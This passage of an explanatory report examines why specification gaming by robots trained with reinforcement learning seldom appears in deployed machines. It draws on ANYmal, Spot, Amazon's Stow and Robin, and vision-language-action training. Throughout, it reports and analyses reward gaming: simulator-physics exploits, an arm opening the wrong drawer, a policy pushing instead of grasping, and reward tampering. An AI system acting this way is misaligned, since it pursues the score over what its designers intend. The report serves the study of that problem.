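Nobody can calculate an upper limit, because nobody knows how likely a case is to become recognisable in public. The effect of that unknown is easy to work out, though. Suppose there have been n cases, and each independently has a probability p of leaving a record from which an outsider could identify specification gaming. The chance of finding none is

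(1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives the largest number of cases that would still have at least a 5% chance of leaving no recognisable record.

| Chance that one case is recognisable | Cases that could all go unrecognised |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

A case is recognisable only if the behaviour becomes public and someone publishes enough to connect it to a training objective. Conspicuous behaviour that a whole fleet repeats is likely to become public. Waymo's engineers noticed the rise in school-bus incidents within weeks of the software's broad release, and school districts were recording violations independently. If hundreds of driverless cars had been gaming their objectives in an equally visible and dangerous way, someone would probably have reported it.

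The second step is much less likely. Suppose 80% of cases came to public attention but only 5% of those led to a published account of the training objective. Then p would be 4%, and as many as 73 cases could go unrecognised. The 5% is a guess, but the recall forms, the regulator's questions and the redacted answers all suggest it is low. For harmless cases p is close to zero, so the absence of reports is almost no evidence that such cases don't occur.

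Rare faults are hard to find, even for the company that owns the cars. Cruise estimated that a software fault in its cars could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury to recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of testing would have about a 90% chance of producing no such collision at the higher rate, and a 99% chance at the lower rate. Cruise knew exactly what it was looking for and still needed about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations to make its estimate.

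More miles on the road would reveal more incidents but not their causes. To learn more about causes, NHTSA could use its standard letter to ask which trained components contributed to the behaviour and what each was trained to maximise. It could start with its inquiry into Waymo's later school-bus incidents, since that inquiry is meant to establish their causes.

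## Why do exploits of simulated physics rarely reach a real robot?

A simulator exploit earns reward only where the false physics holds, so it should fail on a real machine. This may be one reason there are so few recorded cases in working robots. Four-legged robots are a good test of this explanation, because some commercial models now walk with the help of policies trained in simulation.

### From the simulator to the robot

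Sim-to-real transfer means running on a physical robot a policy trained in simulation. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, did this in four steps with ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog:

1. They built a simulated copy from the robot's design files and estimated how wrong its masses and dimensions might be.
2. They recorded how the real motors responded to commands, and trained a small neural network to reproduce that response inside the simulator.
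3. They trained a walking policy by reinforcement learning. The simulated robot practised for nine days of its own time, which took a desktop computer four hours.
4. They copied the finished policy to the robot's on-board computer.

On the robot, sensors provide the numbers that used to come from the simulator. The policy turns them into target angles for the 12 joints 200 times a second. The policy no longer changes and no program computes a reward, so the robot keeps making the motions that earned reward in simulation, even if they now have a different effect.

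Cheney's simulated soft robots, for example, gained energy whenever their lowest cells sank into the floor. A real floor stops a foot at the surface, so a physical copy would probably tremble on the spot. Anyone watching would see that it wasn't travelling and would lose little by discarding the policy. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) reports training ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty.

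Some exploits are less obvious. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define a policy's performance gap as the difference between its expected reward in simulation and in reality. Suppose a policy earns g through motions that work anywhere and e through false physics that has no effect on the real robot. Then

J(simulation) = g + e and J(reality) = g,

so the gap is e. Training raises the sum, whichever part the increase comes from. If e is most of the total, the robot fails its first trial. If e is small, the robot just performs a little worse than expected, and the engineers may keep the policy. Hwangbo and colleagues' fastest policy ran at 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot. Ordinary modelling error could easily explain a shortfall of this size, but so could a slight dependence on false physics.

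Behaviour that exploits modelling errors can also damage the robot, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) warn in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers therefore try to remove such behaviour before the first trial.

### Measuring the real motors

Simulators often use ideal motors, which produce any requested torque (turning force) instantly, whereas real motors respond late and have limits. Hwangbo and colleagues tested how much this matters by training one policy with ideal motors and another with a hand-built motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling, and the legs shook violently. The researchers think the cause was probably delays that the models did not represent properly.

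A short calculation shows how a delay can cause shaking. To calm a swinging joint, a controller applies a torque opposite to the joint's velocity, −kv. If the torque arrives late by a time d, it opposes the velocity the joint had a moment ago. For a joint swinging with velocity V cos(ωt), the average power that the torque adds is

−½kV² cos(ωd).

A controller can steady a swinging leg by applying a torque that opposes the leg's velocity, which removes energy from the swing. On a real robot, the torque arrives late. If the delay lasts between a quarter and three quarters of a swing cycle, the torque adds energy on average. With an illustrative delay of 20 milliseconds, this happens when the leg swings between 12.5 and 37.5 times a second. A policy trained in simulation without the delay could therefore learn quick corrections that steady the simulated leg but shake the real one.

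These two policies may have learned to walk properly in a simulation with perfect motors, and probably weren't gaming anything. A hardware trial can't distinguish a policy that exploited the simulator's errors from one that was merely trained in an inaccurate simulator, because the robot falls over in both cases.

The successful policy was trained with the motor network. To collect data for the network, the researchers moved the real legs for less than four minutes and recorded all 12 motors at once, which produced over a million measurements. On measurements set aside for testing, the network's torque predictions were off by 0.74 newton-metres on average, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor model.

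In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a different method on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They measured how long commands took to reach the motors and added a 5-millisecond delay to the simulator. Their early policies produced less torque on the robot than expected, swung the legs too slowly and overshot the target joint positions. They then searched for joint friction and torque limits that made joint movements in simulation statistically similar to those of the real robot. After one round of this search, they trained a policy that made Spot run at 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

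### Varying the simulator

Some quantities cannot be measured in advance, such as the grip of a floor the robot has not walked on. Domain randomisation deals with these by randomly varying the simulator during training. Miller and colleagues varied the ground's friction and roughness, changed the body's mass by up to 2.5 kg either way, and gave the robot random pushes. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with the mass of each part up to 15% too high or too low.

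In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021). In 2010, Koos and colleagues suggested that the best solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models badly.

With randomisation, the quantity to maximise becomes an average over simulators:

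J(π) = E[J(π, ξ)],

where π is the policy and ξ stands for the friction, mass, delay and other settings of one simulator. Suppose an exploit earns 10 points in simulators where it works and loses 5 where it makes the robot fall, while an ordinary gait earns 6 everywhere. In a single simulator where the exploit works, it wins by 10 to 6. If it works in only a share p of the random simulators, it earns

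10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

on average, which beats 6 only if p is above about 73%. Randomisation therefore removes exploits that need particular settings.

Randomizing a simulator's physical parameters does not remove an exploit that works in every version of the simulator. The numerical error that let Sims's swimming creatures gain energy by twitching is present whatever the creature's mass, so randomizing the mass would change how much energy a twitch produced but would not eliminate the gain. The remedy is a shorter time step or a more accurate numerical method.

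A policy can also do well on the simulators it was trained on and worse on others. Muratore and colleagues report that this bias is always optimistic and shrinks on average as the number of simulators grows. The 2019 paper by Muratore, Gienger and Peters uses an estimate of the bias to decide when to stop training. Even so, training with randomised simulator settings does not guarantee good results on hardware. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) reports experiments with five separately trained policies per method on each of two physical robot tasks. The policies trained with settings drawn uniformly at random performed unpredictably.

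### A walking reward, term by term

Even with accurate physics, a robot learns to walk well only if the reward excludes gaits that are physically possible but useless or harmful. The table lists the terms of the full reward that Hwangbo and colleagues published for walking at a commanded speed. The last column is inferred from the formulas, because the paper doesn't name a bad gait for each term.

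| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Gait it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | Up to 2.5 points per second for matching the commanded speed and direction | Standing still, or wandering off |
| Turning rate | Up to 1.5 points per second for matching the commanded turn | Walking in circles |
| Torque | Penalty on the square of each joint's torque | Walking in a strained crouch |
| Joint speed | Penalty on the square of each joint's speed | Thrashing the legs |
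| Foot clearance | Penalty when a moving foot is above or below 7 cm | Shuffling, or stepping needlessly high |
| Foot slip | Penalty on the sideways or forward speed of a foot on the ground | Skating |
| Orientation | Penalty for tilting the body | Walking nose-down or leaning over |
| Smoothness | Penalty on the square of the change in torque between steps | Jerking or buzzing |

With the signs printed in the formulas, the two tracking terms would penalise good tracking. The paper describes them as rewards, so the table lists them that way.

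The size of each penalty matters as much as which penalties are included. A robot loses 2 points per second for each foot sliding at 1 metre per second, so skating on all four feet at that speed loses 8 points per second. That is more than the 4 points per second it can gain from perfect tracking.

But if the penalties are too high from the start, the robot learns to stand still, since any motion loses more points than it gains. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied all the penalties in the table by a factor that began at 0.3 and rose towards 1. After each round of training, they raised the factor to the power 0.997, which takes it to 0.9 after about 810 rounds. At the start, skating would incur a penalty of 2.4 points per second and still gain points overall, but by the end it would not.

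Falling over can pay too. An attempt lasts six seconds but ends early if the body hits the ground, with a penalty of 1 point. Suppose the designer had penalised tracking errors in proportion to their size, and an untrained robot lost 2 points per second. Staying upright to the end would cost 12 points, while falling at once would cost 1. Hwangbo and colleagues avoided this with a formula in which the worst possible tracking earns zero:

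reward = c / (eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ),

where x is the tracking error, scaled in the case of body velocity, and c sets the size of the reward. It is c/4 when the error is zero and approaches zero as the error grows.

Miller and colleagues' reward for Spot has terms that Hwangbo and colleagues' reward lacks. One penalises feet that spend unequal times in the air, which should prevent a limp. Others penalise feet that land hard or come too close together. These terms are included because a robot can move in any of these ways and still follow a speed command.

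### Commercial robots that learned in simulation

At least two commercial four-legged robots use policies trained this way, according to their makers. One is ANYmal, which the Swiss company ANYbotics sells for inspecting industrial sites. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*, the company's first inspection robot, launched in 2019, did not perform well enough. In 2020 ANYbotics became the first user of a reinforcement learning tool from the university ETH Zurich. By late 2025, about 200 of its robots were in use.

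In Unmanned Systems Technology's *ANYbotics ANYmal D* (2021), ANYbotics co-founder Péter Fankhauser says that learning produced much more robust walking than hand-built models. According to ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility*, the company trains the robot entirely in simulation, then tests the result on a physical robot before sending it to customers. The company's *Behind Trekker Data* calls ANYmal the first commercial robot with AI-based mobility software, but this is a marketing claim.

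Spot followed with software release 4.0 in 2024, as Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* describes. This release combines a learned policy with a model-based controller. Spot's earlier software repeatedly predicted the results of dozens of possible step patterns and carried out the one with the best score. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the learned policy made this parallel search unnecessary, while the model-based controller still does the part of the job it already did well. The faster policy in Miller and colleagues' research project replaced Spot's standard controller completely.

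Boston Dynamics trained its policy in more than a million simulations with random stairs, terrain and friction. The reward had terms for following navigation commands, staying upright and not bumping the body into things. Before release, the company ran the policy on its own test robots, which together walk more than 2,000 hours a week. When engineers could reproduce a robot's fall in simulation, they added the situation to the training or test set.

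Spot's previous controller fell once every few hundred hours on average. At one fall every 500 hours, 2,000 hours of walking should produce about four falls, so a week of testing on that scale can reveal faults that an afternoon in a laboratory would miss. But the tests detect only what Boston Dynamics measures or what engineers notice in the logs, so a gait that wears out a gearbox over two years could pass.

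Both makers describe ordinary faults. ANYbotics' *Release 24.07*, a notice to customers about a new stair-climbing policy, says the policy reduces slips and stuck feet on uneven steps. The company asks operators to watch closely the first time the robot climbs each staircase and to report unexpected behaviour. Boston Dynamics describes falls and says its new policy made them less likely, even on very slippery ground.

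A fall lowers the score under Boston Dynamics' reward, so it is a competence failure. ANYbotics has not published the reward for its commercial policy, so the slips are harder to classify, but a robot gains nothing obvious from getting its foot stuck. Neither company reports a case of specification gaming. Companies are unlikely to dwell on odd behaviour in pages written to sell robots, so the lack of reports is only modest evidence that gaming doesn't happen. The pages are better evidence that policies trained in simulation can do useful work for years without depending heavily on false physics.

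### Unwanted behaviour that obeys physics

A hardware trial exposes behaviour that real physics makes impossible, but it does not stop physically possible behaviour that the reward failed to exclude. Luo and colleagues' arm learned in simulation, from a faulty reward model, to open the wrong drawer, and it also opened the wrong drawer on a real cabinet.

The examples from walking robots are milder. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained ANYmal to get up after a fall. Training a policy to stand up was as easy as the other tasks, but training one to do it safely took several revisions of the reward. They found it difficult to write a formula for concerns such as hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts. A real robot that throws itself upright can smash a sensor, but a simulated sensor doesn't break, so the motion scores as well as a gentle one unless the reward has a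 term for the impact.

The reward did not measure some of the unwanted effects. The recovery policy worked equally well whether it updated its commands 20 or 100 times a second, but the researchers ran it at the higher rate because the robot made less noise. A noisy robot that gets up would pass any test of getting up. Whether the noise counts as specification gaming depends on whether the designers wanted a quiet robot. Training did not favour the noise over a quieter alternative.

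The policy for maximum speed made ANYmal run with long, uneven periods in the air, a pattern not commonly seen in animals, and pushed its motors to their torque and speed limits. This gait transferred to the robot and broke its speed record by 25%. The researchers considered it a success, but an inspection company that wanted its motors to last might consider the same gait a fault, and running it on the robot would not show which view was right.

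These examples show why reward gaming could persist in a hardware trial, and why engineers spend time on foot clearance and smoothness after the robot can walk. None of them is a documented case of a working robot gaming its reward.

### Does a wrong assumption carry over?

Krakovna and colleagues regard a simulator bug as one example of a wrong assumption about the task, so they think the same problem can arise outside simulators. They add that wrong assumptions become more likely as tasks become too complex for designers to consider every detail.

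The argument is right about where the fault lies, but it applies to a robot like ANYmal only if exploiting the wrong assumption earned reward during training, because a policy can't learn the exploit otherwise. The outcome then depends on where the assumption is false.

| Assumption | False during training in simulation? | False in the real world? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs cannot pass through each other | Yes | No | The policy exploits it, then fails on hardware |
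| The reward model checks which drawer opened | Yes | Yes | The policy exploits it, and the behaviour transfers |
| Road-network software has no security holes | No, if the simulator has none | Yes | Training in simulation cannot discover the exploit |

The third row is Krakovna and colleagues' traffic-routing example. A system trained in a simulator without security holes would have no experience of exploiting them. It might exploit one by accident after release, but if its policy no longer changed, the resulting reward could not reinforce the behaviour. The example is more convincing if the system continues to learn after release, or if its simulator includes a copy of the faulty software.

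Their warning about reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the reward itself, for instance by changing the computer that stores it, applies only under the same condition. They point out that designers usually assume such tampering is impossible, which holds in a sealed simulator but not in the physical world. A walking policy that has finished training, however, has no reward to tamper with.

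Exploits of a simulator's errors about people are more likely to carry over to a real robot than exploits of its errors about contact or friction. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent people as simple figures with fixed movement patterns and basic reactions, and that a policy could exploit this. Suppose a delivery robot trains among simulated pedestrians who always step aside. If the reward favours short journey times and penalises only collisions, the robot gets more reward by driving straight at people than by going round them.

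Most real pedestrians would step aside too, so the robot would probably complete its first trial quickly and without a collision. The false assumption in the simulator is that everyone can get out of the way in time. The trial would reveal it only if the robot met someone who could not, such as a person on crutches.

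## How does the way working robots are built keep cases rare?

Many working robots were never trained by trial and error. A factory arm that repeats one weld has no reward to exploit, so it would produce no cases of specification gaming even if every simulator exploit worked in reality. The failure of physics exploits on real hardware therefore explains the lack of cases only among robots that were trained by trial and error.

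### Motions that people wrote

A conventional industrial arm follows a program. A technician moves the arm to each position the job needs, stores the positions, and sets the order of the moves. The arm's controller computes a path from one position to the next. In each joint, a feedback loop compares the measured angle with the planned one and corrects the motor. If the technician stores a wrong position, the arm goes there every time.

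A typical robot vacuum also follows written rules. It maps the rooms, covers the floor in rows, and backs away when something presses its bumper. Some models use trained networks to recognise obstacles such as cables, but written rules still determine where they drive. The Roomba that reportedly learned to reverse had a learned policy only because its owner added one.

Warehouse robots use more learning, and Amazon has described two of its own in detail. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric shelves, which have elastic bands across the front to hold the contents in. By the time of the paper, the robot had put away more than 500,000 items in a large warehouse.

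| Job | How the deployed robot did it |
|---|---|
| Find the items on the shelf and their depth | Trained networks |
| Estimate how much space the robot could make | Written rules |
| Choose an item, a bin and a way of inserting it | Written ranking based on past success rates; the researchers also tested a learned model |
| Move the arm to the shelf | A table of about 300,000 paths computed in advance |
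| Push items aside and insert the new one | Written sequences of moves with force control |

The networks in the first row learned from labelled images. Training scored them on how closely their outputs matched the labels. Because the images and labels are fixed, a network can improve that score only by becoming more accurate, not by doing something to the shelf.

Robin, Amazon's package-sorting robot, is an industrial arm with eight suction cups that lifts packages from a pile one at a time. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how it chooses each pick. A model trained on about 395,000 recorded picks predicts each possible pick's chance of success. The software ranks the picks by this learned score, and the arm carries out the highest-ranked one that passes checks for reach and collisions.

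Choosing the highest prediction favours picks that the model overrates, a weakness that also affects robots planning with a learned model of the world. Here the effect was too small to raise the failure rate, which fell from 7.7% under the best hand-written ranking to 6.3% under the learned one in a test with more than a million picks per method. A companion paper, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), puts Robin's workload at up to 6 million packages a day.

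Stow's experimental planner had a score that would be easier to game. It chose the action with the highest expected stowing rate,

P(success) × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + P(failure) × N/(T + t₀),

where N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time spent, and t₁ and t₀ are the predicted times for a success and a failure. In this formula, the only difference between one failure and another is how long it takes. When the robot inserted an item without first making space, a failure in which it kept hold of the item took 18.2 seconds on average. A failure that ended in a defect, usually an item on the floor, took 10.2 seconds. By this measure, dropping the item is the cheaper way to fail.

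A planner could therefore raise its score by preferring actions that tend to fail by dropping items. There is no evidence that Stow's planner did this. The learned planner raised the stowing rate from 307.6 to 326 items an hour, a gain of 6% (given as about 7% in the text), but Hudson and colleagues do not report separate drop rates for the two planners. The learned planner also had few possible ways to game its score, since it chose among at most 32 items, 52 bins and a handful of written behaviours.

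Another of Stow's faults came from a written rule that the robot should try to insert an item even when an elastic band still overlapped the opening. The reason for the rule was that 60% of these attempts succeeded and each added only one to four seconds. Such overlaps caused 19% of the cases in which items fell. Like Tesla's rolling stop, the rule was badly chosen, and the researchers say it has to change as the system grows.

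The commercial versions of ANYmal and Spot walk with policies trained on a reward, so hand-programmed motion cannot explain the lack of cases in these robots. It is also uncertain how many working robots of each kind there are. Amazon's accounts date from 2023 and 2025 and cover only its own machines.

### Copying without a reward

Imitation learning produces a policy without a reward. In its simplest form, training minimises

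L = average of (π(s) − a)²,

where s is a recorded situation, a is what the demonstrator did in it, and π(s) is what the policy would do. The demonstrations are fixed, so the policy's actions cannot change the situations in which it is scored. Blocking a camera or flipping a brick earns nothing unless a demonstrator did it.

More thorough training moves an imitating policy towards what its demonstrators did, but it moves a reward-maximising policy towards whatever the reward formula ranks highest, which may be something that no person has ever seen or wanted.

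Policies trained by imitation usually fail because their errors build up. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake takes it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of making no mistakes (0.99¹⁰⁰), and on average about 37 steps are wrong. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the average would be one. The dropped parts and missed slots that result are failures of competence rather than specification gaming.

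Imitation also copies the demonstrators' limitations. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared imitation with HIL-SERL, their system for training physical arms by reinforcement learning with human help. Across 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, the imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of trials and HIL-SERL's in 100%. The imitation policies took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL's. More demonstrations did not necessarily help. When the task was flipping an object in a pan, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

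The winning system's developers reported these results themselves, but they gave the imitation policies a similar amount of human help on most tasks. They attribute the difference in speed to the reward. Reinforcement learning favours finishing sooner because later reward counts for less, whereas nothing in imitation training pushes a policy to go faster than the person it copies. The pressure towards speed would also favour a shortcut if the reward allowed one.

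Demonstrators can pass on bad habits too. If a company pays operators for each recorded success, some may learn to leave an object just inside the camera's view of the target area. A policy trained on those recordings would do the same, but only by copying operators who had gamed the payment scheme.

A score can also affect imitation learning indirectly. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, lists filtering demonstrations as one use of automatic scoring. A filter that mistakes failures for successes will keep some bad examples, and the policy will learn from them. The damage is limited to what the demonstrators did, because the policy does not search for new ways to pass the filter.

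However, imitation learning explains little of why known cases are rare among working robots. Neither Stow nor Robin learned its motions from demonstrations, and ANYmal and Spot learned to walk from a reward.

### How much can a physical robot try?

Reinforcement learning can exploit a fault only after coming across it, and a simulator allows far more chances to find one than a physical robot does.

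To teach ANYmal to walk on uneven ground, Rudin et al. ran 4,096 simulated robots at once. Each took 24 control steps between updates of the policy, and training lasted for 1,500 updates:

4,096 × 24 × 1,500 = 147,456,000 steps.

At 50 steps a second, this is about 819 hours of walking. One computer simulated it in under 20 minutes.

HIL-SERL's policies acted ten times a second. The arm practised inserting a memory card for 1.5 hours, which allows at most

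1.5 × 3,600 × 10 = 54,000 steps.

That time included resets and pauses, so the actual total was 32,000 steps. All 12 tasks together took 23.75 hours and 438,000 steps. The simulated robots took about 340 times as many steps to learn one policy as the physical arms took to learn all 12 tasks. A single arm acting ten times a second without a break would need 171 days to take as many steps as the simulated robots did.

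What matters for finding a rare exploit is the number of separate attempts. An attempt at inserting the card lasted at most 100 steps, so 32,000 steps amount to at least 320 attempts. A simulated walk lasted at most 1,000 steps, which gives at least 147,456 attempts. If an exploit turns up by chance with probability p in each attempt, the chance of meeting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

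| How often the exploit turns up by chance | Chance of meeting it in 320 attempts | Chance of meeting it in 147,456 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 attempts | 96% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 10,000 attempts | 3% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000,000 attempts | 0.03% | 14% |

The frequencies in the first column are illustrative, and p would change as the policy learned. One encounter may not be enough, since the behaviour has to earn reward often enough for training to strengthen it. But the table shows that easy exploits should still appear on hardware, while intricate ones should not.

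The recorded physical cases fit this pattern, because a robot can stumble on any of them within a few attempts. The Lego robot shuttled along a straight line, the hobbyist's car drove in circles, and the Sawyer arm moved its gripper straight to the goal without draping the cloth. None of these movements resembles that of the simulated creatures, which launched themselves by touching two corners of their bodies together in a particular way.

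Human help narrows the search further. HIL-SERL typically began with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person corrected the arm during most of the tasks. When the researchers removed both kinds of help in three tasks, the arm never succeeded. Physical arms are still trained this way. *ReF-HIL* (2026) started each of five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and added human corrections. A policy that starts close to a human solution is less likely to arrive at a strange one, and the person watching can stop it if it does.

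Researchers keep the number of physical trials low because trials use resources and can damage the robot. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warned in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that long trial and error can damage a legged robot, and designed an algorithm that needed few trials. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that each attempt takes time, energy and human effort.

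This explanation has two gaps. The first is that a working robot can run a policy that was trained by trial and error in a simulator, as ANYmal does. Rudin et al. report that their simulated robots often dragged a leg or held their bodies unreasonably high or low. These gaits arguably gamed the reward, since they scored well enough to remain after training even though the designers did not want them. The researchers adjusted the reward until the gait was acceptable, and only then moved the policy to the physical robot. Training runs took only 20 minutes, so they could look at a bad gait, change a penalty and start again.

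A fleet also runs many more trials than a laboratory arm. At 5 million picks a day, the rate Li and colleagues reported for Robin during their tests, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per pick would happen about five times a day. Trials are therefore scarce when training uses one or two robots, and a company with thousands of them could search much more widely if it trained on their results.

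### Policies that stop learning

Companies can prevent a working robot from learning new behavior by fixing its policy before release. A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Gao and colleagues explain that new sensor readings can change a robot's next action while its weights stay the same, and that new weights need validation before release.

A robot with frozen weights may still stumble on a shortcut, but no reward can turn the accident into a habit.

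Freezing a policy does not remove habits it has already learned. The policies in the *CriticHack* experiments were no longer learning when they ran on the Franka arm, but those trained on the faulty reward model still opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials.

Working robots can still change after they are deployed. Li and colleagues found that Robin's success model made better predictions after training on more recent picks. On one set of test picks, the chance that it ranked a random success above a random failure rose from 72.5% to 75.5%. Up to 5% of the time while working, Stow accepted a tighter fit than usual or chose a behaviour at random, to collect data for its learned planner.

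Amazon's robots can therefore change through a cycle of recording, retraining and release, which is slower than continuous learning but gives engineers a chance to compare the new version with the old one before it reaches every robot. This check works only if they measure what they want. For example, a planner that stows faster but drops more items would pass a test that counts only stowed items.

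### Limits on speed, force and workspace

Many robots also have limits that override the policy's commands. In most of HIL-SERL's tasks, the policy controlled the motors indirectly, by setting a target position for the hand ten times a second. An engineered controller running 1,000 times a second then pulled the hand towards that target like a damped spring, with a force that increased with the distance to the target.

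An untrained policy might set a target 20 cm below the surface of a table. With an illustrative spring stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the hand would press on the table with 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg load. The controller prevents this by capping the distance it uses in the calculation. If the cap is 1 cm, the spring force cannot exceed 10 newtons, whatever the policy requests. (The damping adds a force of its own, which the cap also bounds.)

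Other limits work the same way. A speed limit slows a motion that is too fast, and a workspace limit keeps the arm out of places where it could hit a person or a wall. Robin's collision check rejects a pick that would hit something, however high its predicted success. Stow's motion planner had to keep accelerations low enough to avoid triggering protective stops.

Such limits would prevent some forms of gaming. A speed limit would have spoiled the simulated pancake robot's throw, and a force limit might have kept the arm in OpenAI's Gym from pushing its table. But limits would not stop a robot from pulling the wrong drawer. Pulling the upper drawer takes about the same speed, force and space as pulling the middle one, so any limit that allows the correct action also allows the wrong one.

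Wan and colleagues treat task success and safety as separate claims about a robot's behaviour. They give the example of a rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of the table. A gripper that closes 0.1 metres from the table satisfies the rule with 0.15 metres to spare, even if it has picked up the wrong cup.

Even a fixed force can be wrong for a particular object. Stow's gripper worked as designed when it held every object with 80 newtons, but 10% of the damage Stow caused came from crushing lightweight boxes.

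Some learned policies run without such protection. On the physical ANYmal, Rudin et al. sent the policy's target joint positions straight to the motors, without additional filtering or constraint checks. This research trial is weak evidence about commercial practice, but it shows that a robot can walk acceptably under a learned policy without an outside limit to correct it.

### Which explanation accounts for most?

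The biggest reason working robots have produced so few known cases is probably that engineers program much of their motion directly. Specification gaming cannot occur in programmed motion, because no training optimised it. Conventional factory arms and typical vacuums move this way, and so do Stow and Robin for most of what they do once they have chosen a target.

Researchers can run only a small number of trials on hardware, so they do much of their reinforcement learning in simulators, where most of the known cases occurred. The small number of trials also explains why the few physical cases are so simple. It matters less for working robots, which can run policies found through trials in simulation.

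Frozen weights rank third because they stop a robot from learning new exploits at work but preserve any it already has, and companies sometimes replace the weights. Imitation learning better protects robots that use it alone. It ranks fourth only because none of the working robots described here learned its motions that way, and it would rank higher if such robots became common.

Limits on speed, force and workspace contribute the least to keeping cases rare. They make a robot safer, but they would not have prevented any of the clear cases on physical robots. The Lego line follower, the circling car, the arm that failed to drape its cloth and the arm that opened the wrong drawer could all have done what they did within those limits.

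The order of the middle three is a judgement, since nobody has counted working robots by how they learned. Unreported cases could also change the order, and are most likely among robots that choose actions by a learned score, such as Stow with its experimental planner. There, someone would have to compare the drop rates to notice a tendency to choose actions that drop items.

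## Where do new training methods bring a gameable score to working robots?

Imitation learning protects a robot from specification gaming only as long as the robot is trained entirely by copying. Vision-language-action models start out trained this way, but developers now often add a stage in which the policy practises a task and a score determines which attempts it should repeat. A software update could therefore introduce a gameable score to a working robot whose policy had previously only copied people.

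### Where a score enters

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training of vision-language-action models as two stages. Developers pretrain a network on images, text, videos of people and recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. According to *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning can follow, often in simulation, where practice reduces the need for more demonstrations.

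| Stage | What training optimises | Can the robot's own behaviour raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Match with recorded data | No |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Match with the demonstrators' actions | No |
| Practice in a simulator | A program's check of the result | Yes |
| Practice on a physical robot | Success labels from people or a classifier | Yes |
| Retraining on recorded work | Whatever test a recording must pass to enter the training data | Yes, if the robot made the recordings itself |

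A robot can also use a score to choose actions without changing its policy. The survey by Wan and colleagues includes systems that generate several possible actions and rank them before the robot moves, much as Amazon's Robin ranks its picks.

*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns adjusting a policy while it is in use, which the paper describes as underexplored in earlier work. Because its weights would not be frozen, a robot that learned this way could learn to game its score while working.

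### The can that the arm pushed

*SimpleVLA-RL* is a good place to see what practice does to a copied behaviour, because its reward is so plain. The policy first learns from demonstrations. Each round of practice in simulation then has four steps:

1. The policy attempts the task eight times from the same starting scene, with extra randomness in its actions.
2. The simulator checks each result and returns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
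3. The program compares each attempt with its group. An attempt with reward R has the advantage (R − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

The third step gives more weight to rare successes. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 4.6 times that of each success in a group where six succeed. The program skips groups whose attempts all have the same result. Li, Zuo and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because it could limit exploration.

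The preprint *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had to move a can to a place beside a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place without grasping it. It also pushed objects instead of grasping them in tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another. The researchers call this behaviour "pushcut".

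Grasping and pushing earned the same reward when they succeeded. Training probably favored pushing because it succeeded more often, since a push can't fail through a missed grasp.

Training optimised a score, and pushing scored well, so the behaviour passes the first two tests for specification gaming. It fails the third because the can ended up where the designers wanted it. The researchers describe pushing as a more efficient solution. The demonstrations show one way to move a can, but the stated goal did not require it. Pushing would count as specification gaming if the designers had wanted the can lifted, for instance because it was open and full.

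Pushcut is still evidence about gaming because it shows that a policy can abandon the demonstrated method when another earns reward more easily. The same process would reinforce a harmful shortcut if the shortcut passed the simulator's check.

The demonstrations limit what the policy can discover, because it needs some successes before it can learn anything from this reward. In five tasks, policies with no task demonstrations succeeded 0% of the time both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised success at moving the can from 9.4% to 51.6%, and with 1,000 it raised success from 28.1% to 61.2%.

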